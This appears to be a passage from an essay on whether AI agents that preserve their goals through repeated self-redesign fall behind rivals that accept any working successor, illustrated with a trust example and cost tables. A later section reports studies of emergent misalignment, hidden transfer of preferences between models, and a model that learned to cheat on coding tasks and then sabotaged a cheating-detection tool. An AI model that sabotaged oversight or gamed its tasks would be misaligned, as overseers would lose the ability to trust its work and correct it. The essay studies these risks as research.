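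Human societies seem to be weaker evidence. The most powerful countries today aren't those that work hardest to stop their citizens' values from changing, which might suggest that strict control is a handicap. But authoritarian states are less competitive for many reasons, such as talented people wanting to leave, and these might not apply to digital minds.

### When checking pays

Suppose an AI now runs Tom's trust and keeps replacing itself with better designs. Without a check, 1% of the designs fail or turn on their makers, and another 4% work but don't have the library as a goal. Each check catches both problems but uses a fraction of the trust's resources. Victor's AI doesn't check anything and accepts any successor that works.

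The table shows how much money is still meant for the library after 100 redesigns, compared with the total that Victor's successors hold. Both men start with the same amount.

| Resources each check takes | Tom's trust always checks | Tom's trust never checks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 165% | 1.6% |
| 3% | 13% | 1.6% |
| 10% | 0.007% | 1.6% |

If a check takes less than 1%, Tom gets ahead because he avoids the designs that don't work. Victor would do better to check too, even though he cares only about how much his successors own. If a check takes more than 5%, Tom does more for the library by skipping it and hoping that some of his successors stay loyal.

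Between 1% and 5%, Tom should check, because the library ends up with more if he does. But he still falls behind Victor, and only because he cares what his successors want. His final value has made him less competitive, which accumulate-then-spend was supposed to rule out.

Tom's disadvantage is smaller if Victor has to examine his designs anyway to see whether they work, because Tom's only extra work is then finding out what goals his own designs have. Victor may also care more about his successor's goals than the objection assumes. If he wants power for himself, a successor that takes his bakeries is no use to him. Only an agent that is happy for anyone powerful to replace it avoids this extra work entirely.

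Tom can also check less thoroughly. If we ignore the designs that don't work and assume that each 0.1% of his resources spent on checking halves the 4% risk of drift, five halvings bring the risk down to 0.125%. A sixth would take another 0.1% of his resources and lower the risk by only about 0.06 percentage points, so he should stop at five, even if the library is the only thing he cares about. He then loses about 0.6% per redesign. After 100 redesigns he has 53% as much for the library as Victor, but after 1,000 he has only 0.2% as much.

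This calculation depends most on the resources needed to halve the risk. For stored digits, that takes almost none, because going from three copies to five makes errors 300,000 times rarer. Nobody knows how much it would take to halve the risk for the motives of a new kind of mind.

### Goals that are harder to hand on

If every goal took the same resources to preserve, competition would favour indifferent people over those who care, but it wouldn't favour Ines's voyage over Tom's library. If some goals took more resources than others, competition would also change the balance between people who care equally.

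A complicated goal takes more data to describe, but the extra data probably matters as little as it did for Shulman's probes. Checking that a successor has understood the goal could be much harder than it is for a simple goal. A tester who wants paperclips can ask a successor what it would count as a paperclip, and they can quickly agree on the answer. But if the goal is for people to flourish, the tester has to judge whether the successor's idea of flourishing is a good one, perhaps for kinds of people who have never existed.

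A pure expander can rely on competition for much of the checking of its successors. A successor that loses interest in growth falls behind, and the others take over. If a successor keeps growing, the expander has what it wanted, whatever the successor's reason. Tom can't rely on competition this way, because a successor that has forgotten the library can keep making money indefinitely.

Openness to new ideas is also hard to preserve. An institution that wants its doctrine never to change can block any argument that makes its members doubt it, but one that wants to learn what is good has to let its successors change their minds for good reasons and still catch changes it wouldn't have endorsed. Dogmatists could therefore use Finnveden and colleagues' most extreme remedies, but those remedies would destroy much of what an open-minded founder hoped to preserve.

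Scruples can increase the resources an agent needs to preserve its goal. Finnveden and colleagues warn that resetting minds and putting them through stressful tests would be seriously wrong if those minds were like humans, and that some AI systems may matter morally. An agent that refused to treat possible minds this way would have to find other tests, while a rival without these scruples could use whichever tests took the fewest resources. It might be possible to design minds that the tests don't harm, in which case both agents could use the same tests.

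Agents also differ in how many resources they would use to prevent their values from drifting. In Finnveden's view, agents with insatiable values would be "obsessed with avoiding unwanted value drift", because most resources are far out in space and drift could waste nearly all of them. Someone who discounts the future, or who wouldn't mind the most likely kinds of drift, might decide that prevention isn't worth it. They keep the resources that prevention would have used and lose little by their own standards, though they may not keep saving for long enough to benefit from the head start.

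One arrangement would even out what different agents give up to preserve their goals. An institution could keep the full goal in one place, with a group of stored minds to interpret it, and require everyone else only to do what those minds would want. Finnveden and colleagues think this loyalty is easier to check than whether thousands of systems each understand a complex set of values, since there is always someone to ask. A system that isn't sure what flourishing means can find out, as long as it wants to do what the interpreters say. Tom, Ines and a paperclip maker would all need the same kind of loyalty from their successors, so none of them would have to give up much more than the others.

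Distance makes this harder because a colony a billion light years away can't wait for answers from home. It needs its own interpreters, and interpreters in different colonies may come to disagree. All three founders would still have to spend resources on loyalty checks that an agent content with any successor could skip.

### What developers can do so far

Carlsmith's talk on whether good values can compete assumes that people already know how to give AI systems the values they choose. Experiments from 2025 suggest that this was still a large assumption.

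Jan Betley and colleagues trained a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. The examples dealt only with code, but when the team asked the model a selected set of questions on other subjects, about a fifth of its answers were disturbing, including some that said AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no such answers. The effect disappeared when the examples made clear that the user wanted flawed code for teaching, so it depended on what the training seemed to imply about the model's motives. Researchers at OpenAI later found that a few hundred good examples were enough to restore normal behaviour, so repair can take little data, at least when someone has noticed the damage.

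It can be hard to notice when one model passes a preference to another. Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues gave a model a fondness for owls and had it write lists of numbers. A second model trained on those lists also became fond of owls, although nobody could see anything about owls in them. The preference carried over when both models came from the same original, but generally not otherwise. A developer could therefore read all the training data carefully and still pass on a preference by accident.

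Researchers at Anthropic studied a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. When they asked it to help write a tool for detecting such cheating, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of cases. Ordinary safety training made it behave well in conversation, but some of the bad behaviour remained on longer tasks, so tests in conversation gave the wrong idea of how it would behave on those tasks.

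Nobody knows how to directly read the goals, if any, of the systems the developers were working with. Future agents may have a much cleaner design and be far better at understanding each other, so the experiments are not much help in estimating the resources they would need to check goals. But the experiments do give reason to doubt that a goal stays the same just because nobody meant to change it, or that good behaviour in tests is enough to show that it has.

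### Paying once

Like the town's public meetings, checking does far more damage as a running cost than as a single one.

Checking an AI design may take a lot of resources, but an agent needs to do it only once, however many identical copies it makes. Suppose the first check takes 10% of the trust's resources, each later check takes the same absolute amount, and the trust's resources double between redesigns. Each check soon takes a trivial share of those resources, as would a fixed sum spent on the people now alive, and the trust always keeps at least 80% of what it would have had without any checks.

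This works only if later designs aren't much harder to check. If the amount needed for a check doubles with each redesign, the tenth check uses up everything the trust has left.

Optimists expect preserving a goal to become easier. Once an agent has a general theory of how to give a mind a goal, it can use that theory for every later design, and it will be cleverer each time. By the time such agents are taking stars apart for materials, the energy needed to examine a successor will be tiny, and a successor that turns against its maker could destroy everything. Even a reckless agent would then have good reason to check repeatedly. On this view, only a handful of redesigns happen while checking still takes a lot of resources, so selection has little opportunity to act.

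The pessimistic reply is that the minds that need checking become more powerful too. A superintelligent AI could probably give a human-sized mind any goal within minutes, but it might not be able to do the same for another superintelligent AI built on new principles. If each new kind of mind needs new ideas, there may never be a general theory, and an agent that stops to look for those ideas gives its rivals time to get ahead.

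Competitors could also agree that everyone must check. Finnveden and colleagues think that much of the cost of stability would be fixed, such as the cost of setting up a body to enforce international agreements or organising governments so that they can keep examining important AI systems. After that, making an institution many times more stable might add little to the cost, although they allow that the last improvements could be the most expensive. Leaders might build much of this anyway. If AI sped up wars and revolutions as much as it sped up thought, even someone who only wanted to stay safe for one human lifetime would need institutions that could survive as much upheaval as used to occur over centuries.

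Such an agreement removes careless agents' advantage, but only among agents that someone can inspect. It would be easiest to enforce before colonists leave for other stars.

Agents could also stop spending on checks if designs stopped improving. Once an agent had the best design that physics allows, it would only have to copy it, and for copying the odds are three in a trillion or better. Shulman's probes could race for billions of years this way, provided that they never needed to learn anything that might change their goals. Total spending on checks would then depend on how many redesigns came first. At 3% per check, and with the same 1% of unchecked designs failing, Tom's trust would have 82% as much as Victor after ten redesigns and 13% as much after a hundred.
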